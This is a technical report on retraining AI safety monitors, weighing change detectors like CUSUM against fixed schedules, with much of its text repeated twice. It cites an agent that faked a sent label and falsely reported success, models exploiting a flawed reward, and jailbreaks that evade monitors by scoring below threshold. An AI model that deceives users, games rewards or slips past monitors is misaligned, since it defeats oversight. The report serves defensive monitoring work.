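# When to retrain AI safety monitors: change detection compared with fixed schedules

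## What safety monitors are and why they go out of date

An AI safety monitor is a classifier that runs alongside an AI system and flags items that may be unsafe. An item can be a user's request, a model's answer, a step taken by an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), or the pattern of numbers inside the model as it computes. Developers train a monitor on labelled examples and test it before launch. After launch, the monitor stays the same until someone updates it, while users bring new kinds of work, attackers try new tricks, the developer releases new versions of the model, and the rules about what is unsafe change.

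Operators can update a safety monitor on a fixed schedule, such as weekly or monthly, or wait for a signal from a change detector. A change detector is a statistical rule that signals when the distribution of a stream of numbers seems to have changed. The best-known ones, CUSUM and Page-Hinkley, need very little computation. Operators' ability to use them to decide when a safety monitor needs updating depends on what the monitor gets wrong and whether its mistakes affect something they can measure.

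### Misuse classifiers and oversight classifiers

Misuse classifiers are monitors that guard against the user. They look for harmful requests, harmful answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its own safeguards. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. It is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it scores from 0 to 1 how likely the conversation is to involve a cyberattack. Its developers trained it on over a million labelled stretches of conversation, some from real deployment and some from an automated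 attacker.

Other monitors are oversight classifiers, which guard against the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor of this kind as any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. The paper's probes are meant to detect agents that lie or that pursue a hidden side task while doing their assigned job.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday errands in simulated applications and put obstacles in the way. In one errand, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem, while another created a text file, gave it the label's filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The team replayed transcripts of such runs through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained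 a probe on that model's activations to detect false claims about what the agent had done.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Both probes give each item a score, and the monitor flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen. A flag can lead to a refusal, a slower and more careful check, or human review.

A monitor's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it fails to flag, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. (Papers often report recall instead, which is one minus the false negative rate.) Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and a small rise in the false positive rate can greatly reduce the false negative rate. Zhang and colleagues' probe caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims when they set its threshold to flag 1% of neutral turns, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at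 5%. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 37 runs with false claims, but the sharp increase is clear.

The 5% setting also looks better than it is, because the 5% is the false-flag rate for each turn, not for the whole run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if a monitor has ten independent chances to flag a harmless task, each with a 5% risk, it will flag the task about 40% of the time. Runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns, so by the same calculation, more than half of the honest runs would get a false flag.

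A monitor's error rates also depend on the traffic it sees. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, then tested the same probe and thresholds on other data. The probe flagged 5.44% of harmless held-out conversations of the same kind, but only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions from another source. On a set of short cybersecurity questions, the false positive rate was 5.73%, but the probe missed 21.3% of harmful requests, compared with 6.9% of harmful passages in the main test. Some of the gap in miss rates comes from comparing isolated requests with passages in long conversations, but real traffic can change in that way too.

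Live traffic adds a further difficulty, since it arrives without labels. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the misuse classifiers that Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tuned two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic the same two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Their final system, which they ran in the background on a month of real traffic, flagged 0.05% of queries. These are flag rates, and a flag rate mixes correct flags with mistaken ones. Writing π for the share of items that are harmful, FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

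flag rate = π × (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × FPR

The operator observes the left-hand side, but the right-hand side has three unknowns. Any of these can change independently, and changes in two of them can cancel out. Learning the error rates requires an audit, in which someone labels a sample of recent items, by hand or with a trusted model, and compares the labels with the monitor's verdicts.

### Flags and alarms

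A monitor takes in one item and returns a verdict on it. A change detector tracks a stream of numbers that the monitor produces, such as its scores or its daily count of flags, and raises an alarm when the stream no longer resembles the reference traffic, a stretch of normal data recorded earlier for comparison.

A monitor and a change detector can both produce false positives, but the two kinds are largely unrelated. A monitor raises a false flag when it flags a harmless item, which leads to an unwarranted refusal for a user or a few minutes of work for a reviewer. A change detector raises a false alarm when nothing has changed, which leads to an unnecessary audit or perhaps retraining. A monitor that consistently flags 5% of harmless items should not set off a change detector, because the rate was also 5% in the reference traffic. False flags are measured by the share of harmless items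 flagged, and false alarms by how long the detector runs, on average, before raising one, which is called the average run length.

The literature does not distinguish between "flag" and "alarm". Gao uses "alarm" when a probe's score crosses its threshold on a single agent task, which this report calls a flag. One of Gao's results is still relevant to change detectors. Thresholds meant to flag safe attempts in at most 10% of cases did so in 18.7% to 20.0% of cases on new test data. A change detector's threshold must also be set on past data, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold up better on new data.

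### What can change

Statisticians classify changes by which part of the data-generating process shifts. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of toxicity moderation, uses the three standard names: covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. Let x be an item and y its correct label, harmful or harmless.

In covariate shift, the distribution of items, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given item, P(y | x), does not. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes the misuse probes Google developed for its Gemini models, reports, for example, that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. A new style of jailbreak is another example, because the request is as harmful as before but its wording is unlike anything in the training data. As Cunningham and colleagues note, adversaries typically develop new attacks to get round defences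 that used to work, so this kind of change is normal for misuse classifiers.

In label shift, harmful items become more or less common (P(y) changes), but harmful items as a group look the same as before, and so do harmless ones (P(x | y) is unchanged). A burst of copycat requests after a news story would be an example, if they resemble requests the monitor already handles.

In concept drift, the correct label for a given input, P(y | x), changes, so an item that was harmless last month is harmful now. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) call this real drift in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, as opposed to virtual drift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes. A safety monitor's correct labels depend on a written policy, so concept drift can happen overnight when that policy is revised.

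Unlike a spam filter, a safety monitor can also go out of date because the model it watches changes. A probe takes its input from that model's activations, and a new version of the model can alter all of them at once. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, cites a finding that small drift in such representations can collapse a classifier's accuracy while its confidence stays high. Changes in the model can also affect monitors that read text. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained on a flawed reward, which favored something other than good work. The models exploited the flaw in at least 59% of coding attempts and at least 93% of attempts on two other kinds of task, compared with an average of 5% for control models. A second model monitored their chain of thought, the reasoning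 that a model writes out before it answers. This monitor stayed the same while the reasoning it depended on changed, and its biggest failures were misses.

A new model version can cause any or all of the three shifts that statisticians distinguish. It is worth treating separately because the developer causes the change and knows its date.

### Harmful shift

Most changes in traffic, such as those between weekdays and weekends or between term time and holidays, do not harm a monitor's performance. Xin and colleagues stress that a statistically detectable shift need not make a moderation system less safe, and that a small rise in abuse aimed at particular groups can matter a great deal even when the overall distribution of text barely changes.

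A harmful shift is a change in the data that raises the monitor's false negative rate (misses) or false positive rate (mistaken flags). These rates differ from the number of mistakes per day, which can rise simply because there is more traffic. A harmful shift can be small or go unnoticed, such as a slight change in wording that makes the monitor fail. The arrival of many new users is not a harmful shift if the monitor handles their requests correctly.

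Harmful shifts tend to go unnoticed at first. In Leong's example, a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, but there is no error signal until labels arrive. In production, labels usually don't arrive in real time, so discovering the drop can take days or weeks. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the same problem in deployed safety classifiers, citing work on how jailbreak detectors degrade as usage changes and attackers adapt. It also cites two methods for detecting harmful shift directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas track a model's observed errors, which requires labels. Amoukou and colleagues replace the labels with a trained estimate of the error, so their method depends on how accurate that estimate is.

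### Four hard cases

On an ordinary day, a hypothetical service handles 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful. Its misuse classifier misses 10% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it raises about 140 flags, 90 correct and 50 mistaken.

Suppose the service opens in a new country and harmless traffic arrives in a language that was rare before. This is a large covariate shift. Any change detector that watches the text will raise an alarm, which is correct in the narrow sense that the traffic has changed. The monitor may still not need an update. If it scores the new items as low as the old ones, its false positive rate has not changed and there is nothing to repair. If it flags them more often, the operator will notice the higher flag rate, but that could equally mean that attackers have found the service. Unlabelled data can show that something changed but not whether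 the change did any damage, a limit that Xin and colleagues acknowledge for their own measure of drift in text. An audit of a few hundred items would show whether the monitor is flagging harmless traffic by mistake. It would not measure misses, because no harmful request in the new language has arrived yet, so the operator would have to write or translate some test cases.

If harmful requests double from 100 to 200 a day and the monitor catches all of them, flags rise from about 150 a day to about 250. A detector that tracks the flag rate will quickly raise an alarm, but the monitor needs no update because neither error rate has risen. This matters when interpreting experiments. Leong tested change detectors by switching a stream from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and acknowledges that alarms in this set-up respond to the mix of prompts as well as their wording, and that the test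 measures detection of a change in scores, not of lost accuracy. A high detection rate in such a test therefore doesn't show that the monitor has become less accurate.

The case is less clear if harmful items become twice as common and the monitor still misses one in ten. The false negative rate stays at 10%, but the number of harmful items that get through doubles from 10 to 20 a day. Xin and colleagues call the share of all items that are both harmful and missed the false-negative prevalence, and an operator who cares about harm done will care about this number. The right response may still be to lower the threshold, which takes minutes, rather than to replace the monitor. When harmful items are twice as common, an item with a given middling score is up to twice as likely to be harmful, so it becomes worth flagging items with lower scores.

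In the third case, the worrying one, a new jailbreak circulates and brings 50 extra harmful requests a day, all of which score below the threshold. The monitor still raises 140 flags, but misses rise from 10 a day to 60, and the false negative rate rises from 10% to 40%. The monitor needs an update, yet the flag rate hasn't changed. Sandoval and Topcu explain that harmful traffic the monitor misses is counted as passed, so the number of blocked items stays the same. When they injected ten categories of harm, one at a time, into simulated traffic guarded by the open classifier Llama-Guard-3, most of the resulting errors were misses of this kind.

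In a worse variant, half of the existing attackers switch to the jailbreak and no new ones come. Flags fall from 140 to about 95, which sets off a detector that watches for drops. But flags would fall the same way if those attackers had given up and left, and only the switch to the jailbreak calls for urgent retraining.

Some other unlabelled signal might reveal the jailbreak. The jailbreak's wording may be odd, or it may disturb the monitor's internal state without pushing the final score over the threshold. A detector will catch it only if the signal the operator chose to track changes. Even Sandoval and Topcu's detector, which uses estimates of the classifier's own errors, has this limit: they warn that it can miss a loss of accuracy that leaves its monitored counts unchanged. If the jailbroken requests look like ordinary traffic in every quantity the operator records, no detector that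 relies on those quantities will find them.

Last, suppose the deployer rewrites the policy, and the new rules take effect on the first of the month. This is pure concept drift, because the rules change while the traffic stays the same. Unlabelled data therefore cannot reveal the change, but the deployer doesn't need to detect it because it already knows the date.

Whether a monitor needs an update after a rule change depends on what it has already learned. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request counts as a violation even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that had never learned such a rule had a detection rate about twelve percentage points lower for violations of it than for violations of the rules they had trained on. A third classifier, whose training did cover the rule, caught 91% and had little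 to gain from an update. The sensible trigger here is the rule change itself, followed by a test on freshly labelled examples, because a weekly schedule would respond only eventually and a change detector would never respond.

### Two policies and four premises

Scheduled retraining updates the monitor at fixed intervals regardless of the data, while alarm-triggered retraining updates it only when a change detector goes off. Hinder and colleagues describe a similar distinction in research on learning from data streams. Passive methods adjust a model continuously, active methods detect drift and then train a new model, and hybrids do both. Scheduled retraining is a coarse passive method that makes its adjustments in batches, for example every week or month.

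The appeal of alarms is easy to state. A schedule spends labels, computing time and staff attention in quiet months, and each new version of a monitor may lose something that the old one did well. In a bad week, meanwhile, the next date on the calendar may be too far off. An alarm promises fewer updates and faster ones. The promise rests on four premises:

1. Harmful shifts show up in the signal that the change detector watches.
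2. The alarm comes soon enough to beat the calendar.
3. False alarms are rare enough, or cheap enough, for the operator to afford them.
4. An update made after the alarm repairs the monitor.

Visibility seems to me the premise most at risk, and the silent jailbreak shows how it fails.

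## What safety monitors are and why they go out of date

An AI safety monitor is a classifier that runs alongside an AI system and flags items that may be unsafe. An item can be a user's request, a model's answer, a step taken by an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), or the pattern of numbers inside the model while it computes. Developers train a monitor on labelled examples and test it before launch. After launch, the monitor stays the same until somebody updates it, but users bring new kinds of work, attackers try new tricks, developers release new versions of the model, and the rules about what is unsafe change.

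Operators can update a safety monitor on a fixed schedule, such as weekly or monthly. Or they can wait for a signal from a change detector, a statistical rule that tracks a stream of numbers and flags when their distribution seems to have changed. The best-known detectors, CUSUM and Page-Hinkley, take very little computation. Whether they can identify when a safety monitor needs updating depends on what the monitor gets wrong and whether its mistakes affect something the operator can measure.

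### Misuse classifiers and oversight classifiers

Some monitors, such as misuse classifiers, guard against misuse by users. They look for harmful requests, harmful answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse classifier that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. It is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it produces a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the current passage is to involve cyber misuse. Its developers trained it on over a million labelled passages, some from real deployment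 and some from an automated attacker.

Other monitors, called oversight classifiers, guard against the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines such a monitor as any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. The paper's probes look for agents that lie or pursue a hidden side task alongside the assigned one.

In an example closer to everyday use, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026, *AgentDecept*) gave agents ordinary errands in simulated applications and put obstacles in the way. In one errand, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user. Another created a text file, gave it the label's filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The team replayed transcripts of such runs through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash,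 and trained a probe on that model's activations to detect false claims about what the agent had done.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Both probes give each item a score, and the monitor flags the item if its score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. A flag can lead to a refusal, a slower and more careful check, or human review.

A monitor's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it fails to flag, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. (Papers often give recall instead, which is one minus the false negative rate.) Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and a small increase in false positives can greatly reduce false negatives. When Zhang and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all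 of them at 5%. The sharp rise is clear, although the exact percentages are imprecise because there were only 37 runs with false claims.

The 5% setting also looks better than it is, because the 5% applies to each turn rather than to the whole run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains that if a monitor has ten independent chances to flag a harmless task, each with a 5% risk, it will flag the task 40% of the time. Runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns, so by the same arithmetic, more than half of the honest runs would get at least one false flag.

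A monitor's error rates also depend on the traffic it sees. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, then tested the unchanged probe on other data. It flagged 5.44% of harmless held-out conversations of the same kind, but only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions from another source. On a set of short cybersecurity questions, it flagged 5.73% of harmless requests and missed 21.3% of harmful ones, compared with 6.9% of harmful passages missed in the main test. Some of that gap comes from comparing isolated requests with passages in long conversations, but traffic can change in this way too.

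Live traffic adds a further difficulty, since it arrives without labels. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the misuse classifiers that Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tuned two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic the same two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Their final system, which they ran in the background on a month of real traffic, flagged 0.05% of queries. These are flag rates, and a flag rate mixes correct flags with mistaken ones. Writing π for the share of items that are harmful, FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

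flag rate = π × (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × FPR

The operator observes the left-hand side, but the right-hand side has three unknowns. Any of these can change without the others, and changes in two of them can cancel out. To learn the error rates, someone has to audit the monitor by labelling a sample of recent items, by hand or with a trusted model, and comparing the labels with the monitor's classifications.

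### Flags and alarms

A monitor evaluates one item at a time. A change detector tracks the monitor's scores, daily count of flags or other numerical outputs over time, and raises an alarm when they no longer resemble those from the reference traffic, which is normal data that the operator recorded earlier for comparison.

Monitors and change detectors can both produce false positives, but these are largely unrelated. A monitor raises a false flag when it flags a harmless item, which leads to an unwarranted refusal for a user or takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A change detector raises a false alarm when nothing has changed, which leads to an unnecessary audit or perhaps a whole round of retraining. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless items every day gives a change detector no reason to raise an alarm, because the rate was also 5% in the reference traffic. The rate of false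 flags is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. False alarms are measured by the average run length, which is the average number of items that go by before the detector raises one.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Gao, for example, uses "alarm" when a probe's score crosses its threshold on a single agent task, which this report calls a flag. Gao also found that thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of safe attempts flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of them on new test data. Change detectors could have the same problem, because their thresholds are also set on past data and there is no obvious reason to expect them to work better on new data.

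### What can change

Statisticians classify changes in data by which part of the data-generating process has changed. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of toxicity moderation, uses the three standard names: covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. Let x be an item and y its correct label, harmful or harmless.

Covariate shift is a change in the items a monitor receives, P(x), without a change in the correct label for any given item, P(y | x). For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers the misuse probes Google developed for its Gemini models, reports that existing kinds of probe performed badly when inputs changed from short to long. A new style of jailbreak is also covariate shift, because the request is as harmful as ever but the wording is unlike anything in the training data. As Cunningham and colleagues note, adversaries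 typically develop new attacks to get round defences that used to work, so this kind of shift is normal for misuse classifiers.

In label shift, the proportion of harmful items, P(y), changes, but the distribution of content within the harmful and harmless groups, P(x | y), stays the same. A burst of copycat requests after a news story would be an example, if the requests resemble ones the monitor already handles.

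Concept drift is a change in the correct label for a given input, or formally in P(y | x). For example, an item that was correctly labelled harmless last month might now be correctly labelled harmful. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, call this real drift, and use virtual drift to mean a change in only the distribution of the inputs. A safety monitor's correct labels depend on a written policy, so a change to that policy can cause concept drift overnight.

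Unlike a spam filter, a safety monitor can also go out of date because the model it watches changes. A probe takes its input from that model's activations, and a new version of the model can alter all of them at once. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, cites a finding that small drift in such representations can collapse a classifier's accuracy while its confidence stays high. Monitors that work from text have a similar weakness. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained on a flawed reward that favored something other than good work. The models came to exploit the flaw in at least 59% of coding attempts and at least 93% of attempts on two other kinds of task, against an average of 5% for control models. Their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before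 it answers, changed too. Another model, which stayed the same, monitored that reasoning, and its biggest failures were misses.

A new model version can cause any of the three shifts that statisticians distinguish, or several at once. It deserves separate treatment because the developer makes the change and knows when it happens.

### Harmful shift

Most change does not make a monitor worse. For example, traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, and between term time and holidays. Xin and colleagues stress that a statistically detectable shift need not make a moderation system less safe, and that a small rise in abuse aimed at particular groups can matter a great deal even when the overall distribution of text barely changes.

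A harmful shift is a change in the data that raises the monitor's false negative rate (misses) or false positive rate (mistaken flags). The definition uses rates because more traffic alone can increase the number of mistakes per day. A harmful shift can be small or go unnoticed, such as a slight change in wording that defeats the monitor. A large influx of new users is not a harmful shift if the monitor handles their requests correctly.

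Harmful shifts tend to be hard to notice. Leong gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The drop produces no error signal until labels arrive, which in production usually doesn't happen in real time, so discovering it can take days or weeks. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes a similar point, citing work on how jailbreak detectors degrade as usage evolves and attackers adapt. It also points to two methods that target harmful shift directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas track a model's observed errors, which requires labels. Amoukou and colleagues replace the labels with a trained estimate of the error, so their method depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

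### Four hard cases

A hypothetical service handles 10,000 items a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its misuse classifier misses 10% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It raises about 140 flags on an ordinary day, 90 correct and 50 mistaken.

Suppose the service opens in a new country and harmless traffic arrives in a language that was rare before. This is a large covariate shift, and any change detector that watches the text will probably raise an alarm. The alarm is correct in that the traffic has changed, but the monitor may not need an update. If the monitor scores the new items as low as the old ones, its false positive rate has not moved and there is nothing to repair. If it flags them more often, the operator will notice the flag rate rise, but the rise could equally mean that attackers have found the service. Unlabelled data can show that something changed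 but not whether the change did any damage, a limit that Xin and colleagues acknowledge for their own measure of drift in text. An audit of a few hundred items would show whether mistaken flags have increased. It could not measure misses, because no harmful request in the new language has arrived yet, so the operator would have to write or translate some test cases.

Now suppose that harmful requests double from 100 to 200 a day and the monitor catches all of them. Flags rise from about 150 a day to about 250. A detector watching the flag rate will go off quickly, but the monitor needs no update because neither error rate has risen. Leong tested change detectors by comparing a stream of mostly harmful prompts with a harmless reference, and notes that an alarm in this set-up responds to the mix of items as well as their wording, and that the test measures detection of a change in scores, not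 of lost accuracy. A high detection rate in such a test therefore doesn't show that the monitor has become less accurate.

The case is less clear if harmful items become twice as common and the monitor still misses one in ten. The false negative rate remains 10%, but the number of harmful items that get through doubles from 10 to 20 a day. Xin and colleagues distinguish this rate from the false-negative prevalence, which is the share of all items that are both harmful and missed. An operator who cares about harm done will care about the false-negative prevalence. The right response may still be to lower the threshold, which takes no retraining, rather than build a new monitor. When harmful items become twice as common, an item with a given middling score is up to twice as likely to be harmful, so flagging becomes worthwhile at a lower score.

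A silent jailbreak is more worrying. It circulates among attackers and brings 50 extra harmful requests a day, all of which score below the threshold. The monitor still raises 140 flags a day, but misses rise from 10 a day to 60, and the false negative rate rises from 10% to 40%. The monitor needs an update, but the flag rate doesn't show it. Sandoval and Topcu explain that missed harm is counted as passed traffic, so the number of blocked items doesn't change. When they injected ten categories of harm, one at a time, into recorded traffic guarded by the open classifier Llama-Guard-3, most of the resulting errors were misses.

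If half of the existing attackers switch to the jailbreak instead and no new ones come, flags fall from 140 to about 95, and a detector set to catch drops will raise an alarm. But flags would fall in much the same way if those attackers had given up and left, so an operator can't tell from the drop alone whether the monitor needs urgent retraining or none at all.

The jailbreak might show up in some other unlabelled signal, since its wording may be odd or it may disturb the monitor's internal state without pushing the final score over the threshold. Detection then depends on whether the chosen signal changes. Sandoval and Topcu warn that their detector can miss a loss of accuracy that leaves its monitored counts unchanged, even though it uses estimates of the classifier's own errors. If the jailbroken requests look like ordinary traffic in every quantity that the operator records, no statistical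 method applied to those quantities will find them.

Finally, suppose the deployer rewrites the policy, and the new rules take effect on the first of the month. This is pure concept drift, because the rules change while the traffic stays the same. Unlabelled data therefore cannot reveal the change, but the deployer does not need to detect it because they already know the date.

Whether a monitor needs an update after a rule change depends on what its training covered. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause under which an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request counts as a violation even if its answer contains nothing explicitly harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that hadn't been trained on such a rule had recall about twelve percentage points lower for the new clause than for the familiar ones. A third classifier, whose training did cover the rule, caught 91% of violations and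 would not have benefited from a correction. The sensible trigger for an update is the rule change itself, followed by a test on freshly labelled examples. A weekly schedule would update the monitor within days, but a change detector on unlabelled traffic would go off only by accident.

### Two policies and four premises

Scheduled retraining updates the monitor at fixed intervals regardless of the data, while alarm-triggered retraining updates it only when a change detector raises an alarm. In research on learning from data streams, Hinder and colleagues draw a similar distinction between passive methods, which adjust a model continuously, and active methods, which detect drift and then train a new model. They also mention hybrids that do both. Scheduled retraining is a coarse passive method that adjusts the monitor in batches, such as once a week or once a month.

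The appeal of alarms is easy to state. A schedule spends labels, computing time and staff attention in quiet months, and each new version of a monitor may lose something that the old one did well. In a bad week, meanwhile, the next date on the calendar may be too far off. An alarm promises fewer updates and faster ones. The promise rests on four premises:

1. Harmful shifts show up in the signal that the change detector watches.
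2. The alarm comes soon enough to beat the calendar.
3. False alarms are rare enough, or cheap enough, for the operator to afford them.
4. An update made after the alarm repairs the monitor.

Visibility, the assumption that a harmful shift will change the watched signal, is the premise most at risk. If the signal stays flat, no alarm triggers an audit, and there are no labels to reveal the problem. Sandoval and Topcu ran into this when they simulated several attack campaigns in a row. In two of the five sequences, their detector eventually stayed silent through a campaign, and without an audit they could not confirm that the campaign had done no harm. A schedule that collects fresh labels at each update limits this blind spot to the interval between updates.

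A fair comparison of how quickly alarm policies and schedules respond to a change uses the total time until a new monitor is in service. For an alarm policy, that total is the detection delay, the time the operator spends checking the alarm, and the retraining latency, which is the time from the decision to retrain until the new monitor is in service. A schedule has the same retraining latency but replaces the detection delay with the wait for the next date. With weekly updates, that wait averages three and a half days if the change is equally likely to come at any moment. A detector that needs ten days of traffic is therefore slower than a weekly schedule, however few mistakes it makes.

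How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm that triggers an audit of a few hundred items wastes some labelling. But if every alarm triggers a full retraining, frequent false alarms mean retraining at random times, which loses the savings from using change detection.

Fixed schedules and change detection both assume that retraining will repair the monitor, but this assumption can fail. Hinder and colleagues show that the error of a fixed model can change while the best available model stays the same. For example, noise can make harmful and harmless items harder to tell apart, and retraining then produces much the same classifier with the same higher error. Oversight has its own version of this problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that a more capable monitor helped only where the written reasoning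 still contained information that predicted the rewarded behaviour. Where that information is gone, a new monitor reading the same text will still miss the behaviour, even if the alarm was prompt and correct. The operator then needs a different source of evidence, such as the agent's actions or the model's activations.

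## How CUSUM and Page-Hinkley detect a change

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from factory quality control. An inspector measures parts to tell when a machine has gone out of adjustment, but the measurements also vary a little by chance. An older tool, the Shewhart control chart of 1931, takes samples of a fixed size and raises an alarm when the average of one sample crosses a limit. Because the chart treats each sample separately, it detects a large jump at once, but a small, lasting shift may never push a sample's average over the limit.

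E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published an alternative in 1954. According to a summary by EPFL, Page wanted to detect changes in a "quality number", such as the mean of a measurement, and proposed a criterion for when to take corrective action. Page's method is to keep a running total of deviations and act once it gets too large. The operator of a safety monitor has much the same problem, with scores or flags instead of measurements and an audit or retraining as the corrective action.

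The method now goes by two names. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that quality-control papers usually cite Page and use the name "CUSUM", while machine-learning papers on drift use "Page-Hinkley test", adding the name of a statistician who studied the method around 1970. The algebra is nearly identical, but the usual implementations set the reference mean differently, which can determine whether an alarm is ever raised.

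### From evidence to a running sum

Take a stream of numbers x_1, x_2 and so on that follows a distribution p0 until some unknown moment and p1 afterwards, and assume for now that the operator knows both. Each value carries some evidence about which distribution it came from. The log-likelihood ratio measures that evidence:

s_t = log( p1(x_t) / p0(x_t) )

The log-likelihood ratio of a value is positive if the value is more probable after the change than before, and negative if it is less probable. Because of the logarithm, the evidence from independent values can be combined by adding their log-likelihood ratios.

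Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, build a whole family of detectors on one property of this ratio. As their chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* explains, its average is negative before the change and positive after it. A plain running total of s_t therefore sinks while nothing is wrong and starts to climb when the change comes. The level of the total means little, since it may have been sinking for months. What matters is how far it has climbed from its lowest point, and CUSUM tracks that climb directly:

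S_t = max( 0, S_(t−1) + log( p1(x_t) / p0(x_t) ) ), starting from S_0 = 0

The detector raises an alarm the first time S_t reaches h, the alarm threshold. (This has nothing to do with the threshold at which a monitor flags an item.)

The reset at zero is the main reason the method detects a change quickly. If 10,000 normal items each contributed −0.5 on average, a total without a reset would stand at −5,000. A change that made each item contribute +0.5 would then need another 10,000 items to bring the total back to zero. With the reset, the sum is never far below the threshold when a change begins.

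Page derived the same rule from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald had published a few years earlier. In that test, data are collected until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Page proposed restarting the test after each "no change" result and stopping at the first "change" result. He also suggested ending each test as soon as the evidence falls to zero, which later mathematicians proved is the best choice.

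CUSUM can signal a change after any item in the stream, and it needs to store only one number. Cutting the stream into blocks and testing each one separately adds delay, because a block test can only reach a decision at the end of a block. Flammia, Khitrin and colleagues (2026) chose CUSUM over block tests for this reason in *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection*, which studies quantum computers that drift out of calibration and need costly downtime to recalibrate.

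### The allowance, the threshold and nine values

For a shift in the mean of normally distributed data, the log-likelihood ratio becomes very simple. First standardise each value by subtracting the mean of the reference traffic and dividing by its standard deviation, so that normal values average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If the operator wants to detect a rise of Δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio of a standardised value z is Δ(z − Δ/2). Dividing the sum and the threshold by Δ leaves

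S_t = max( 0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k ), with k = Δ/2

A value counts as evidence of a change only if it exceeds the reference mean by more than the allowance, a constant k. Lower values count as evidence against a change.

This example uses nine standardised values: 0.2, −0.4, 0.1, 1.3, 0.9, 1.8, 0.7, 1.6 and 1.2. The allowance k is 0.5, which suits a rise of one standard deviation, and the threshold h is 4. The first three values are below the allowance, so S stays at zero. The fourth raises S to 0.8, and the next five raise it to 1.2, 2.5, 2.7, 3.8 and 4.5, so the alarm comes at the ninth value. No value exceeds 2, so a rule that flags single values above 2 or 3 would not have raised an alarm. With these settings S is also the log-likelihood ratio, so an S of 4.5 means that the last six values are about 90 times as probable if the mean has risen to 1 as they are if it is still 0.

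The trace also gives an estimate of when the change happened. S was last at zero at the third value, so the best guess is that the change began at the fourth. *Change Detection Algorithms* shows that this is the maximum likelihood estimate. Flammia and colleagues propose using it to decide which earlier computations to discard and rerun. A monitor's operator could likewise use it to choose which past traffic to recheck for harmful items that got through.

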